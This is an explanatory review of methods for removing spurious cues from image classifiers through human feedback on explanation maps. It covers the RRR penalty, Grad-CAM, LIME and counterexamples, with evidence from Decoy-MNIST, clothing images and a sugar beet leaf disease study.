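# Correcting learned biases in image classifiers through human feedback on their explanations: methods and evidence

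## How a classifier learns a false cue and how feedback on its explanations works

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "malignant" to a photograph of a mole or "waterbird" to a photograph of a duck. It learns from images that people have already labelled, through a training procedure that adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It can therefore learn to rely on any feature that happens to accompany a label in those images. A false cue is a feature that accompanies a label but has no part in what the label means, such as a coloured patch that appears beside harmless moles but not cancerous ones. Researchers also call such cues shortcuts, spurious correlations or confounders, and call reliance on them "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioner's face.

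Since 2017, researchers have tried to repair classifiers that learned a false cue by showing people a visual explanation of a decision, asking them to mark what should not have influenced it, and retraining on those marks. It is hard to tell whether the retrained classifier has stopped using the cue or the cue just no longer appears in its explanations.

### Why ordinary testing misses a false cue

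Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the frame, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the images by position, so it did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers stopped tying position to shape.

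At least three rules classify the training images correctly: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). Developers normally split one collection of images at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the false cue is in the test set too. All three rules therefore also work on the test images, and a high score does not show which one the classifier learned. Only images that differ systematically from the training set, such as ones with the shapes moved or resized, can distinguish between the rules.

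Nothing in the data shows whether a star in the top right corner is labelled "star" because of its shape or its position, so training does not favour shape. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, gives several reasons why networks often learn the false cue instead of the real feature. The cue may be easier to learn, or it may be less noisy and so predict the label better in the data at hand. Very large networks can also memorise the few training images that lack the cue, so they can fit the training data without learning anything else.

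The survey's running example is a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. That correlation exists in nature. Other correlations come from how people collected the images, as when a photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird photographs and none of the landbird ones. In both cases, whether the cue is false depends on the task. If the aim were to recognise habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird a distraction. The best argument for asking a person is that the developers' intended task can't be determined from the images alone.

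Geirhos and colleagues say that more data does not reliably help, because large datasets contain systematic biases too. They describe a pneumonia classifier that performed well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

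### Three ways to draw an explanation map

An explanation map shows how much each part of an image contributed to a classifier's decision, as calculated by a particular method, the explainer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether such maps help people notice a false cue. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. These included a husky on snow, which the classifier labelled a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it labelled a husky. At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 named the snow or background as a feature it might be using. After seeing the explanation maps, 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow. The maps clearly helped, although the sample was small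 and the cue was very obvious.

Input gradients are the simplest explainer. For each pixel, the program computes the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel's value, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. The resulting map has the same resolution as the image. But a derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it may not predict what happens when somebody paints over a whole patch. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that gradients are near zero for confident predictions, which makes them hard to interpret. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) add in *Grad-CAM* that pixel-gradient maps for "cat" and "dog" look nearly identical on a photograph containing both animals.

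Grad-CAM, their alternative, works on convolutional networks, which pass small pattern detectors across the whole image. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each recording where one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a grid and averages these into a single weight $\alpha_k$ for that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

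$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result does differ between cat and dog, but it is coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14 by 14 cells. The program has to stretch it to fit the image, so a small cue can blur into its surroundings. Setting negative values to zero also discards evidence against the class.

LIME, the explainer from the husky experiment, needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It cuts the image into superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels), greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each damaged copy $z$. It then fits a linear formula $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where $z'$ lists which patches survived, by minimising

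$$\sum \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Patches with large positive weights $w$ support the class, and the map shows only a limited number of them, ten in one example. A linear formula misses patches that matter only in combination. LIME also misses cues that are not patches. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no single region is responsible. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) warn in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that the map can be imprecise because the damaged copies are a random sample.

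All three explainers show which parts of an image matter to the classifier's decision, but not which property of those parts. Teso and colleagues point out that if the map highlights a red sports car, the decision may depend on the presence of a car, on its being a sports car, or on its being red. This ambiguity matters a good deal when the false cue is on the object itself, but hardly at all when the cue is separate from it, like a patch beside a mole.

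### The feedback loop

Sometimes a map alone shows people enough to fix the problem. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine, and Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added more female doctors and male nurses to the training set while keeping its size the same. The first network scored 82% at test time, and the retrained one scored 90% on a more balanced test set. But this repair needs new images in which the cue is absent or reversed, which a hospital may not have.

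Explanation feedback works with the images already at hand. It grew out of active learning, in which a program picks unlabelled examples and a person labels them. Teso and Kersting (2018) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* that the person can correct the label when the classifier calls a husky a wolf, but has nothing to correct when it correctly identifies a wolf because of the snow. They therefore attached an explanation to every prediction and let the person correct that too, a method they called explanatory interactive learning (XIL).

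*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides the feedback loop into four steps, which the wolf example can illustrate.

1. Select. The program or its developer chooses an image, by hand, at random or by a rule such as "take the one the classifier is least sure of". That last rule has a drawback here, since a strong false cue tends to make a classifier confident, and the snowy wolves may never come up.
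2. Explain. The classifier predicts "wolf" and the explainer draws a map, with the snow highlighted.
3. Obtain. A person confirms or corrects the label and marks the snow as irrelevant. The marking is a mask, a grid the size of the image with ones on the marked pixels and zeros elsewhere.
4. Revise. The developers retrain the classifier on the label and the mask together. The loop then starts again, until the budget runs out or the classifier is good enough.

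Experiments often shorten this process. In their main comparison, Friedrich and colleagues supplied a mask for every training image from the start, and nobody reacted to individual explanations. The comparison therefore tests the fourth step but provides little evidence about the third.

For revision, many methods share one general loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(X),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\, \text{expl}_X\big)$$

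Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's adjustable numbers, $X$ for the images and $y$ for their correct labels. The first term is the prediction error, which is the only term in ordinary training. The second is the explanation error, which measures the disagreement between the map that the explainer computes, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$, and the person's marks, $\text{expl}_X$. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanation error relative to the prediction error. The feedback has no effect if $\lambda$ is zero, and if it is very high, training can produce a classifier whose maps match the person's marks but whose predictions are wrong.

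In a penalty method, the explanation error grows with the importance that falls inside a region marked irrelevant. RRR ("right for the right reasons", 2017) computes this error by summing the squared input gradients inside the region. The penalty doesn't apply to the rest of the image, so a classifier that stops using snow to recognize a wolf may start using the wolf itself or the pine trees behind it.

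A reward method uses a mask of the relevant region, the animal, and increases the error as the explanation map departs from that mask. Friedrich and colleagues argue that annotators find it harder to specify the right reason than to point out a wrong one, partly because the relevant area is usually smaller than the irrelevant one. They also caution that rewarding attention to the animal does not guarantee that the false cue loses its influence.

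Counterexamples change the training data instead of the loss. In Teso and Kersting's version, the program makes several copies of the image with the same label and alters the part that the person marked. It can fill that part with random values, set it to some other value, or paste in the same part from another training image of the same class, though this last option achieves little if every image of that class contains the cue. The copies weaken the correlation between snow and wolves but do not remove it, because the original images stay in the training set. The method works with any classifier and any explainer, because the map is only used to show the person what to mark. Penalties and rewards need a differentiable map, so they use input gradients or Grad-CAM instead of LIME.

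### Measuring whether the cue still counts

One kind of evidence comes from the explanation maps themselves. Friedrich and colleagues introduced the wrong-reason score, WR, which gives the share of the false cue's region that a map marks as important:

$$WR(X, M) = \frac{\text{sum}\big(b_\alpha(\text{norm}^+(\text{expl}_\theta(X))) \circ M\big)}{\text{sum}(M)}$$

The function $\text{norm}^+$ sets negative values in the map to 0 and scales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. The function $b_\alpha$ then sets every pixel above a threshold $\alpha$ to 1 and all others to 0; the threshold can be the average pixel value over all the maps in the test set. Multiplying pixel by pixel (the symbol $\circ$) by the mask $M$ keeps only the cue's region, and the division gives the share of that region's pixels that exceed the threshold. If the cue is a square of 16 pixels and 4 of them exceed the threshold,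 WR is 0.25. A lower WR is better, but the score depends on the explainer and the threshold, and its inventors say that a low value does not mean the classifier now relies on the right feature.

Overlap measures compare the highlighted part of a map with a mask of the object, for instance by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Higher scores are better. A cruder variant, the pointing game, counts a hit whenever the map's highest point lands on the object. All these measures evaluate the map, and they reflect the classifier's behavior only as far as the explainer is faithful to it.

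A broken-cue test measures accuracy, without using the explainer, on images in which the false cue no longer appears with its usual label or appears with the opposite one, like the stars and moons in new positions. Average accuracy can still mislead if most of the test images keep the old pairing. For example, a test set of 1,000 bird photographs might have 480 waterbirds over water, 480 landbirds over land, and 20 of each over the wrong background. A classifier that uses only the background gets 960 right, or 96%. Its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of images split by class and cue, is zero.

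Deleting a false cue from every test image is a weaker test than adding it to images of the opposite class, because a classifier that labels every mole with a coloured patch "harmless" may still do well on moles without one. Both tests require someone to know about the cue beforehand. An unnoticed cue will also be in the test set and will raise the score.

The most direct evidence that a classifier uses a cue comes from changing only that cue in an image. If the prediction changes when snow is replaced with grass, the classifier uses the snow. Selvaraju and colleagues used a test of this kind to judge explainers. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs one after another, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the results with each explainer's map. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement, while Guided Backpropagation, a gradient-based alternative,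 reached 0.168. Even Grad-CAM was therefore only a rough guide to the effect of covering a patch. Such edits also have problems, since a grey rectangle is unusual in a photograph and may affect the prediction for that reason alone.

These measures can disagree. A correction has removed a bias if changing the false cue no longer changes the prediction. If changing the cue still changes the prediction but the explanation no longer shows the cue, the correction has left a hidden bias. Penalty methods can do this because they penalize the explanation map, which only partly accounts for the decision. Suppose a classifier's score depends on the grey level of a small square in steps, and is flat around every grey level that occurs in the training images. The input gradients inside the square are then zero for those images, and so is WR, but repainting the square in a grey from another step changes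 the score. A second explainer might reveal the bias, and Friedrich and colleagues found maps from different explainers that contradicted each other after a correction. Counterexamples are less prone to this problem because they train the classifier on its predictions for images in which the cue has changed.

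## Digits with grey squares: penalising a known false cue

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested a penalty method on a false cue they had planted. They added a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of every image in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. In the training images, the shade of the square was 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit and 255 is white. A zero had a white square, a four a mid-grey one and a nine a nearly black one. In the test images the shade was random, so it carried no information about the digit. Several later groups have reused this dataset, known as Decoy-MNIST.

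On ordinary MNIST, the small network that Ross and colleagues used scored 98% on the training images and 96% on the test images. With the squares, it scored 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test images. Guessing would score 10%, so the network had also learned something about the digits. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to the cue being fairly hard to use. The square can be in any corner, and the shades for neighbouring digits differ by only 25 grey levels.

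Input gradients and LIME both exposed the problem by highlighting the square on a 7 that the network had classified as a 3. But on a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds per map, while input gradients took 0.000045 seconds. This difference matters for a penalty method because it needs a new map of every marked image on each pass over the training data. Mapping 60,000 training images once would take about 26 hours with LIME and about 3 seconds with input gradients.

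### The RRR loss

RRR trains the network to minimise a sum of three terms:

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The index *n* runs over images and *k* over the ten digits, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network assigns to digit *k* in image *n*. Since $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, the term depends only on the probability given to the correct digit, and it shrinks as that probability approaches 1.

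The second term is the explanation error. $A_{nd}$ is the mask's value at pixel *d* of image *n*. For each marked pixel, the program computes how fast the summed log-probabilities change as the pixel gets brighter, and squares the result so that positive and negative effects both count. An image without a mask adds nothing to this term, so people don't have to mark every image.

The third term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small, a common precaution against overfitting that has nothing to do with the feedback.

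Ross and colleagues also considered requiring large gradients on the relevant pixels, but rejected this because those gradients should often be small when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels because human marks can be imprecise. Unlike counterexamples, the penalty also doesn't require choosing a replacement for the marked region.

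The weight of the explanation error, $\lambda_1$, is difficult to choose. Developers usually try several values for such weights and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out images. Here the held-out images contain the same squares as the training images, so this procedure could select a classifier that uses them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are roughly equal in size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. Changing the value by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far higher value the network did no better than guessing.

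When they penalised the squares in all the training images, test accuracy returned to the level that the same network reaches on ordinary MNIST.

### A worked example with two inputs

The effect of the penalty is easiest to follow in a classifier with two inputs and two classes, "seven" and "not seven". Let $x_1$ measure the shape of the digit and $x_2$ the shade of the square. The classifier computes $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and turns it into a probability of "seven", $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The person has marked $x_2$ as irrelevant.

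The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $x_2$ is $(1-p)\,w_2$, and that of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p\,w_2$. RRR adds the two and squares the sum:

$$\text{penalty} = \big((1-2p)\,w_2\big)^2$$

Suppose the cue has a weight of 2. For an image with $p = 0.95$, the sum is −1.8 and the penalty is 3.24. If training halves the weight, the penalty on an equally confident prediction falls to 0.81. Without the logarithm, the penalty would use the derivative of the probability itself, $p(1-p)\,w_2$, which is 0.095 at the original weight and only 0.009 when squared. Penalising the plain probability would therefore have almost no effect on confident predictions, which a strong false cue tends to produce.

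At $p = 0.5$ the penalty is zero, whatever the weight, but the cue still affects the prediction. Raising $x_2$ by one unit would move the probability from 0.5 to 0.88. This is harmless in this small classifier because all images share the weight $w_2$, and the penalty on confident images reduces it. A deep network has no single weight for the cue, so a small gradient on one image does not guarantee a small gradient on another.

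The penalty can also fall without any change in the cue's weight. If $p$ drops from 0.95 to 0.7 while $w_2$ stays at 2, the penalty shrinks from 3.24 to 0.64 because the classifier is less confident. Normally the prediction error limits this, since it rises when the correct answer becomes less probable. A very high $\lambda_1$ makes the penalty outweigh the prediction error, which is probably partly why the network of Ross and colleagues ended up guessing.

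With ten classes, the square's effects on different classes can also cancel in the sum over classes. When the network confidently recognises a 7, for example, brightening the square might raise the score for 3 as much as it lowers the score for 8, and the two effects would add to zero. Ross and colleagues tried penalising only the log-probability of the predicted class and found the results comparable but slightly less stable.

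### Six methods on digits and clothing

Friedrich and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison on these squares. They trained a small convolutional network five times with each method. They also added the squares to Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of the same size and format that shows ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags.

Four of the six methods are penalties. The first is RRR, and the next two are versions of it. RRR-G penalises Grad-CAM maps, and RBR uses influence functions, which estimate how a change to a training image would change the trained network. The fourth, CDEP, comes from *Interpretations are useful* (2019) and penalises an estimate of the marked region's own contribution to the output. HINT, a reward method, pushes Grad-CAM maps towards a mask of the object. The sixth method adds one counterexample per image, with the square randomised. The table gives the average accuracy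 on test images, in per cent.

| Training | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Images without squares | 98.8 | 89.1 |
| Squares, no correction | 78.9 | 58.3 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 78.6 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 |

Every method recovers most of the lost accuracy on digits, but the methods differ on the clothing images. There, RRR matches the accuracy of training without squares, while HINT does no better than no correction. HINT's classifier got 99.0% of the training images right, so it apparently kept using the squares. RRR-G recovers about two thirds of the lost accuracy, and its training accuracy fell from 99.5% to 90.2%, which suggests that the penalty suppressed useful features along with the cue. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. In a network of this size, the map has at most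 8 by 8 cells, so a cell near the square can also cover part of a sleeve or a shoe.

These figures overstate how well some of the methods work, because Friedrich and colleagues chose each $\lambda$ by its accuracy on the test images. A developer who has images with random shades can train on them instead. RRR depends least on this choice of $\lambda$, since it worked over the widest range of values. However, it is slower than ordinary training, taking 492 seconds on the digits, compared with 96 without correction and 178 with counterexamples. RBR took 1,009 seconds.

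Other experiments found an effect in the same direction but of a different size. Teso and Kersting, using a different kind of network on clothing images with squares, measured 48% accuracy without correction, 82% with one counterexample per image and 85% with the input-gradient penalty. With three or five counterexamples per image, accuracy was higher than with the penalty. How much the squares reduce accuracy evidently depends on the network as well as on the images. Ross and colleagues' 55% and Friedrich and colleagues' 78.9% on the digits also show this.

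The same benchmark included photographs of skin lesions, where none of the six methods raised accuracy.

### Wrong masks, few masks and late corrections

Real annotators make mistakes, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the comparison with worse masks. "Half" masks covered only half of the correct region. "Arbitrary" masks marked a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, which contains neither the square nor the object. Arbitrary masks hold no useful information, so a sound method should gain nothing from them. The table shows the percentage-point change in test accuracy compared with no correction.

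| Method | Digits: correct | Digits: half | Digits: arbitrary | Clothing: correct | Clothing: half | Clothing: arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
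| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

CDEP gains 17.8 points on the digits from masks that mark nothing of interest, almost as much as from correct ones, so the annotator's knowledge of the squares can't explain that gain. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP fails a basic sanity check, but leave the cause open. The penalty may smooth the whole network, since Ross and colleagues note that penalising gradients everywhere can by itself improve accuracy on new data. Friedrich and colleagues also read CDEP's small gains with empty masks (3.5 and 6.0 points) as a further failure, but those gains are smaller than their standard deviations.

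By contrast, arbitrary masks lowered RBR's score by 22 points on the digits and 37 on the clothing. On the digits, the standard deviation across the five runs was almost 40 points, so training probably collapsed in only some of them.

Friedrich and colleagues describe half masks as nearly as good as correct ones for all methods. Their results support this for RRR on the digits, but RRR loses 7 points on the clothing, and counterexamples lose most of their benefit on both datasets. With counterexamples, if the program randomises half of the square, the other half still has the shade that goes with the label, so the network learns the false cue again from the new training image. RRR may avoid this problem because suppressing a convolutional network's response to grey in one half of a square also tends to suppress it in the other.

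On the clothing images, HINT gains nothing with correct masks of the whole object but 21 points with masks of half the object. Friedrich and colleagues do not explain this odd result. They gave HINT a weight of 0.1 on the clothing images, against 1,000 on the digits, so its explanation error may have had little effect on training. This experiment is too weak a basis for concluding that reward methods can't deal with such a cue.

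They next tested how many masks a correction needs, by drawing random subsets before training. For the 60,000 digit images, RRR needed only a few dozen masks, and counterexamples needed considerably more. An earlier experiment by Ross and colleagues suggests that how the masks are used in training matters too. They made tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, and used masks to steer it from one rule to the other. This took masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When they included the masked images in every training batch, 50 were enough.

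People usually discover a false cue after they have trained the classifier. Friedrich and colleagues imitated this by training for 50 passes over the data without correction before switching each method on. All the methods except CDEP and RBR recovered the lost accuracy. With RRR, accuracy first dropped sharply because the explanation error was suddenly very large, and then rose again. Friedrich and colleagues think better tuning would avoid the drop. The recovery is one of the more encouraging results in the benchmark, since retraining a large model from scratch can be prohibitively expensive.

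### Marking the object or marking the cue

An annotator with limited time can mark what the classifier should ignore or what it should use. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (*Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, 2022) compared these two kinds of feedback, using Grad-CAM for both. They used clothing images with squares in random corners, and a second version in which all images of a class had the square in the same place.

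Hagos and colleagues measured the overlap between the maps and the objects with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. When the squares were in random corners, the score was 0.27 without feedback, 0.44 with feedback marking the objects and 0.65 with feedback marking the squares. In the second version, the scores were 0.21, 0.44 and 0.70. They conclude that marking the cue is the better use of an annotator's time.

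The evidence for that advice is weaker than it looks. Without feedback, their classifier scored 87.7% on the first version and 88.0% on the second, close to the 89.1% that Friedrich and colleagues measured on clothing without any squares. Both kinds of feedback lowered accuracy, by 1.8 to 3.5 points. The maps also barely overlapped the squares from the start, at 0.05 or less. So the squares had apparently not misled the classifier, and the experiment can't show which kind of mark removes a bias. Strangely, marking the objects produced less overlap with the objects than marking the squares did. The only explanation error that Hagos and colleagues write out penalises the marked region, and they do not say how they adapted it for regions the classifier should use.

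### Why this is the easiest case

The same program that draws the squares in these experiments can also produce masks of the exact pixels they cover, so nobody had to find or mark the false cue.

Ross and colleagues also tried a method that needs no masks. They trained a network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, trained a second network with a penalty on gradients at those pixels, and repeated the process. On Decoy-MNIST, the second network was as accurate as one trained without the squares, but some later networks relied on the squares again. An expert still has to inspect the networks and decide which one uses the right features.

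Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, replaced the annotator with a vision-language model, a program that can highlight the part of an image matching a written phrase. They rewarded their classifier when its map agreed with the highlighted digit. The classifier scored 96.2% on Decoy-MNIST, against 52.8% without correction and 99.0% for RRR. This method avoids drawing masks, but it also relied on knowing the cue, because the phrases they supplied for the background included "corner patch".

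It matters even more that the squares are separate from the digits. Yang and colleagues ran a second test in which each digit had its own colour during training and the colours were reversed at test time. RRR scored 0.1%, the same as no correction. This failure is what one would expect from the loss, because the colour sits on the same pixels as the shape and no mask can separate the two. Yang and colleagues' own method reached 64.9% after they reduced the masks to narrow bands along the edges of the digits. They report the variation between runs only for their own method and do not say whether they reran the others, so the exact figures for RRR warrant some caution.

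Finally, the squares are small, covering 16 of 784 pixels, and always sit in one of four places. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, made a harder version in which the cue fills half the image and changes sides at random. At test time, the cue belongs to a different digit from the one shown. An uncorrected network scored 15.1%. RRR raised this to 72.5%, but reached only 46.2% on the worst digit.

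Heo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to RRR controlling the gradient only at the training images, the same weakness that makes a hidden bias possible. They illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, one of them irrelevant. After training with the penalty, the irrelevant input did not affect the line between the two classes at any training point, but the line curved between those points, so a larger change to that input could still alter the prediction. Strong smoothing of the network straightened the line. They also prove, for a simple family of statistical models, that the output can still shift with the irrelevant input even when the gradient is exactly zero at every training point, and that only a very smooth function keeps the shift small.

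Smoothing also dampens the response to relevant features. In the half-image test, the RRR penalty flattened the gradients in both halves. It reduced the typical gradient in the cue's half to 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient in the digit's half.

Their remedy is to change the marked pixels during training. For each image, the program searches for the change to the marked region that most increases the prediction error, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. The changed image resembles a counterexample chosen to be as difficult as possible. Used alone, this method did slightly worse than RRR on average, at 67.6%, because the marked region is half the image and allows too many possible changes to search. Combined with RRR, it reached 96.9% on average and 95.8% on the worst digit.

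The same group also tested larger images, using about 600 photographs from six classes of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. People had approved masks of the irrelevant regions. Training started from ResNet-18, a mid-sized network already trained on ImageNet. RRR lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3% but raised a second score from 47.9 to 52.5. This score measures how much more the network responds to noise on the object than to noise on the cue. Some of the lost accuracy may come from giving up a cue that still works on ordinary photographs. But the combined method kept accuracy at 94.6% and raised the score to 65.0, so most of the loss was avoidable.

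Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, allow a more direct check for false cues. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove one of 196 patches at a time and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. They then compare the results for patches inside a box around the object with those for patches outside it. On ImageNet, this exposed classes in which several models relied heavily on watermarks or backgrounds. The check requires a box around each object but, unlike all the grey-square corrections, no prior knowledge of the cue. Kang and colleagues use it only for detection and do not retrain the models.

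## Diseased leaves: experts correct a plant classifier

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and plant scientists, trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with *Cercospora beticola*. This fungus causes the crop's most destructive leaf disease. One network scored 99%, largely by using the gel under the leaves. The team came across this false cue by accident, whereas the researchers who drew grey squares on digits had planted theirs.

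The team grew the plants in a greenhouse, sprayed some with fungal spores and kept those in plastic bags at 100% humidity for two days. They later stamped out leaf discs 2 cm wide and laid them on agar, a nutrient gel. The healthy discs came from untreated plants. A camera recorded each disc once a day for five days. This produced 2,410 usable images, 504 of healthy discs and 1,906 of infected ones. The team put all images of the same disc in either the training set or the test set, so the network could not score well by memorising individual discs.

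The team used a hyperspectral camera, which measured light every 2 to 3 nanometres from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, or from violet into the infrared. An ordinary colour photograph records only three bands of light at each point. The team trained one network on the hyperspectral data and another on colour images made from three of the measured wavelengths.

Only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. The rest could look healthy to the human eye, at least in colour, so even an expert can't say where the evidence of disease should be in those images. Schramowski and colleagues argue that penalising wrong reasons may suit this kind of problem better than rewarding right ones, because an expert can still say where the evidence should not be.

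### How the team found the agar strategy

The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on healthy discs and the accuracy on infected discs. A network that labels every disc infected scores 50%, although it would classify 79% of the images correctly. Over five training runs, the colour network averaged 89% and the hyperspectral network 99%. The 99% looked suspiciously high for such a difficult task, so the team examined the networks' Grad-CAM maps.

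To see how common each pattern was, they used a program to group the maps. It shrank each map, used a Fourier transform to describe its coarse and fine structure, linked it to the most similar maps, and divided the linked maps into clusters. The team added the Fourier step to separate strategies they had already noticed in single images, so the clustering mainly confirmed what they had seen.

When the hyperspectral network classified a disc as healthy, the map covered large parts of the leaf, but when it classified a disc as infected, the map lay on the agar, even if the leaf had obvious spots. The colour network was less extreme. *Right for the Wrong Scientific Reasons* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that this network used the spots where they were visible and often the agar where they were not.

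The team also measured the light reflected by the agar and found that it differed between healthy and infected discs. The agar therefore carried information the network could use, which makes it less likely that the maps were misleading. If the fungus changes the agar, this difference may even be a real sign of infection in the laboratory, but it would be missing in a field, where leaves don't lie on agar.

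### One rule and a penalty on the last layer

Plant physiologists looked at the trained network's predictions and maps and contributed a single rule, that the background was always a wrong reason. The team then gave every image a mask with zeros on the leaf and ones everywhere else. They describe this as a simulated interaction because nobody corrected the maps one by one. This kind of feedback takes little effort, and it was possible because the leaf and the agar occupy separate parts of the image.

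To apply the masks, Schramowski and colleagues moved the RRR penalty from the input pixels to the last convolutional layer, from which Grad-CAM computes its maps. The explanation error becomes

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_{k} c_k\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

Here $h_{nd}$ is the output of that layer at position *d* for image *n*, and $c_k$ is a weight that makes up for the small number of healthy discs. The prediction error uses the same weights, and the rest of the loss is unchanged.

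The penalty can miss some of the background's influence. In a deep network, each position in the last layer responds to a wide area of the image, so a position over the edge of the leaf also responds to the agar around it, but the mask exempts that position from the penalty. The penalty also doesn't act on the Grad-CAM map itself. Because Grad-CAM uses each grid's average gradient, a background position can be highlighted in the map even when its own gradient is zero.

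The team chose the penalty's weight, $\lambda_1$, by looking at the resulting maps. They settled on 20 for the hyperspectral network. They tried values from 0.1 to 1,000 for the colour network, but none produced acceptable maps in all five runs. They suggest that the hyperspectral network was easier to correct because it can use information from the leaf outside the visible range. Because the team used the maps to choose the weight, the improved maps are hardly independent evidence that the correction worked.

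### Accuracy after the correction

The corrected hyperspectral network's maps highlighted only the leaf. They covered nearly all of the leaf in healthy discs, and in infected discs they often highlighted specific areas, including the visible disease spots that the first network had not used. The colour network still used the background in some cases.

Ordinary test accuracy can't show whether this was an improvement, because the test images came from the same laboratory and contained the same agar. The team had no images without the cue, so for the hyperspectral network only, they made some by replacing everything outside the leaf with a uniform background. They set the background's value at each wavelength to an average from the training images, taken over either the areas outside the leaf or the whole image. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

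| Network and test images | No correction | RRR on the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, original background | 89 | 87 |
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99 | 95 |
| Hyperspectral, average of areas outside the leaf | 81 | 87 |
| Hyperspectral, average of whole image | 50 | 82 |

This broken-cue test supports the study's main claim. The uncorrected network's accuracy fell from 99% to 81% with one replacement background and to 50%, no better than guessing, with the other. The network therefore did depend on the background, as its maps suggested. The corrected network was more accurate with both replacements.

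However, the corrected network's accuracy also fell when the background changed, from 95% to 87% or 82%. A network that used only the leaf would have stayed at 95%, because the team did not alter the leaf. The correction therefore reduced the dependence on the background but apparently left a mild hidden bias, which the maps no longer showed. Some of the loss may have another cause, since the network had never seen a leaf on a perfectly uniform background.

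Deleting the agar from the images is also a weaker test than swapping it. The team could have edited their existing images to put infected leaves on agar from healthy discs, and healthy leaves on agar from infected discs. If the corrected network had stayed accurate on these images, the case for the correction would be much stronger.

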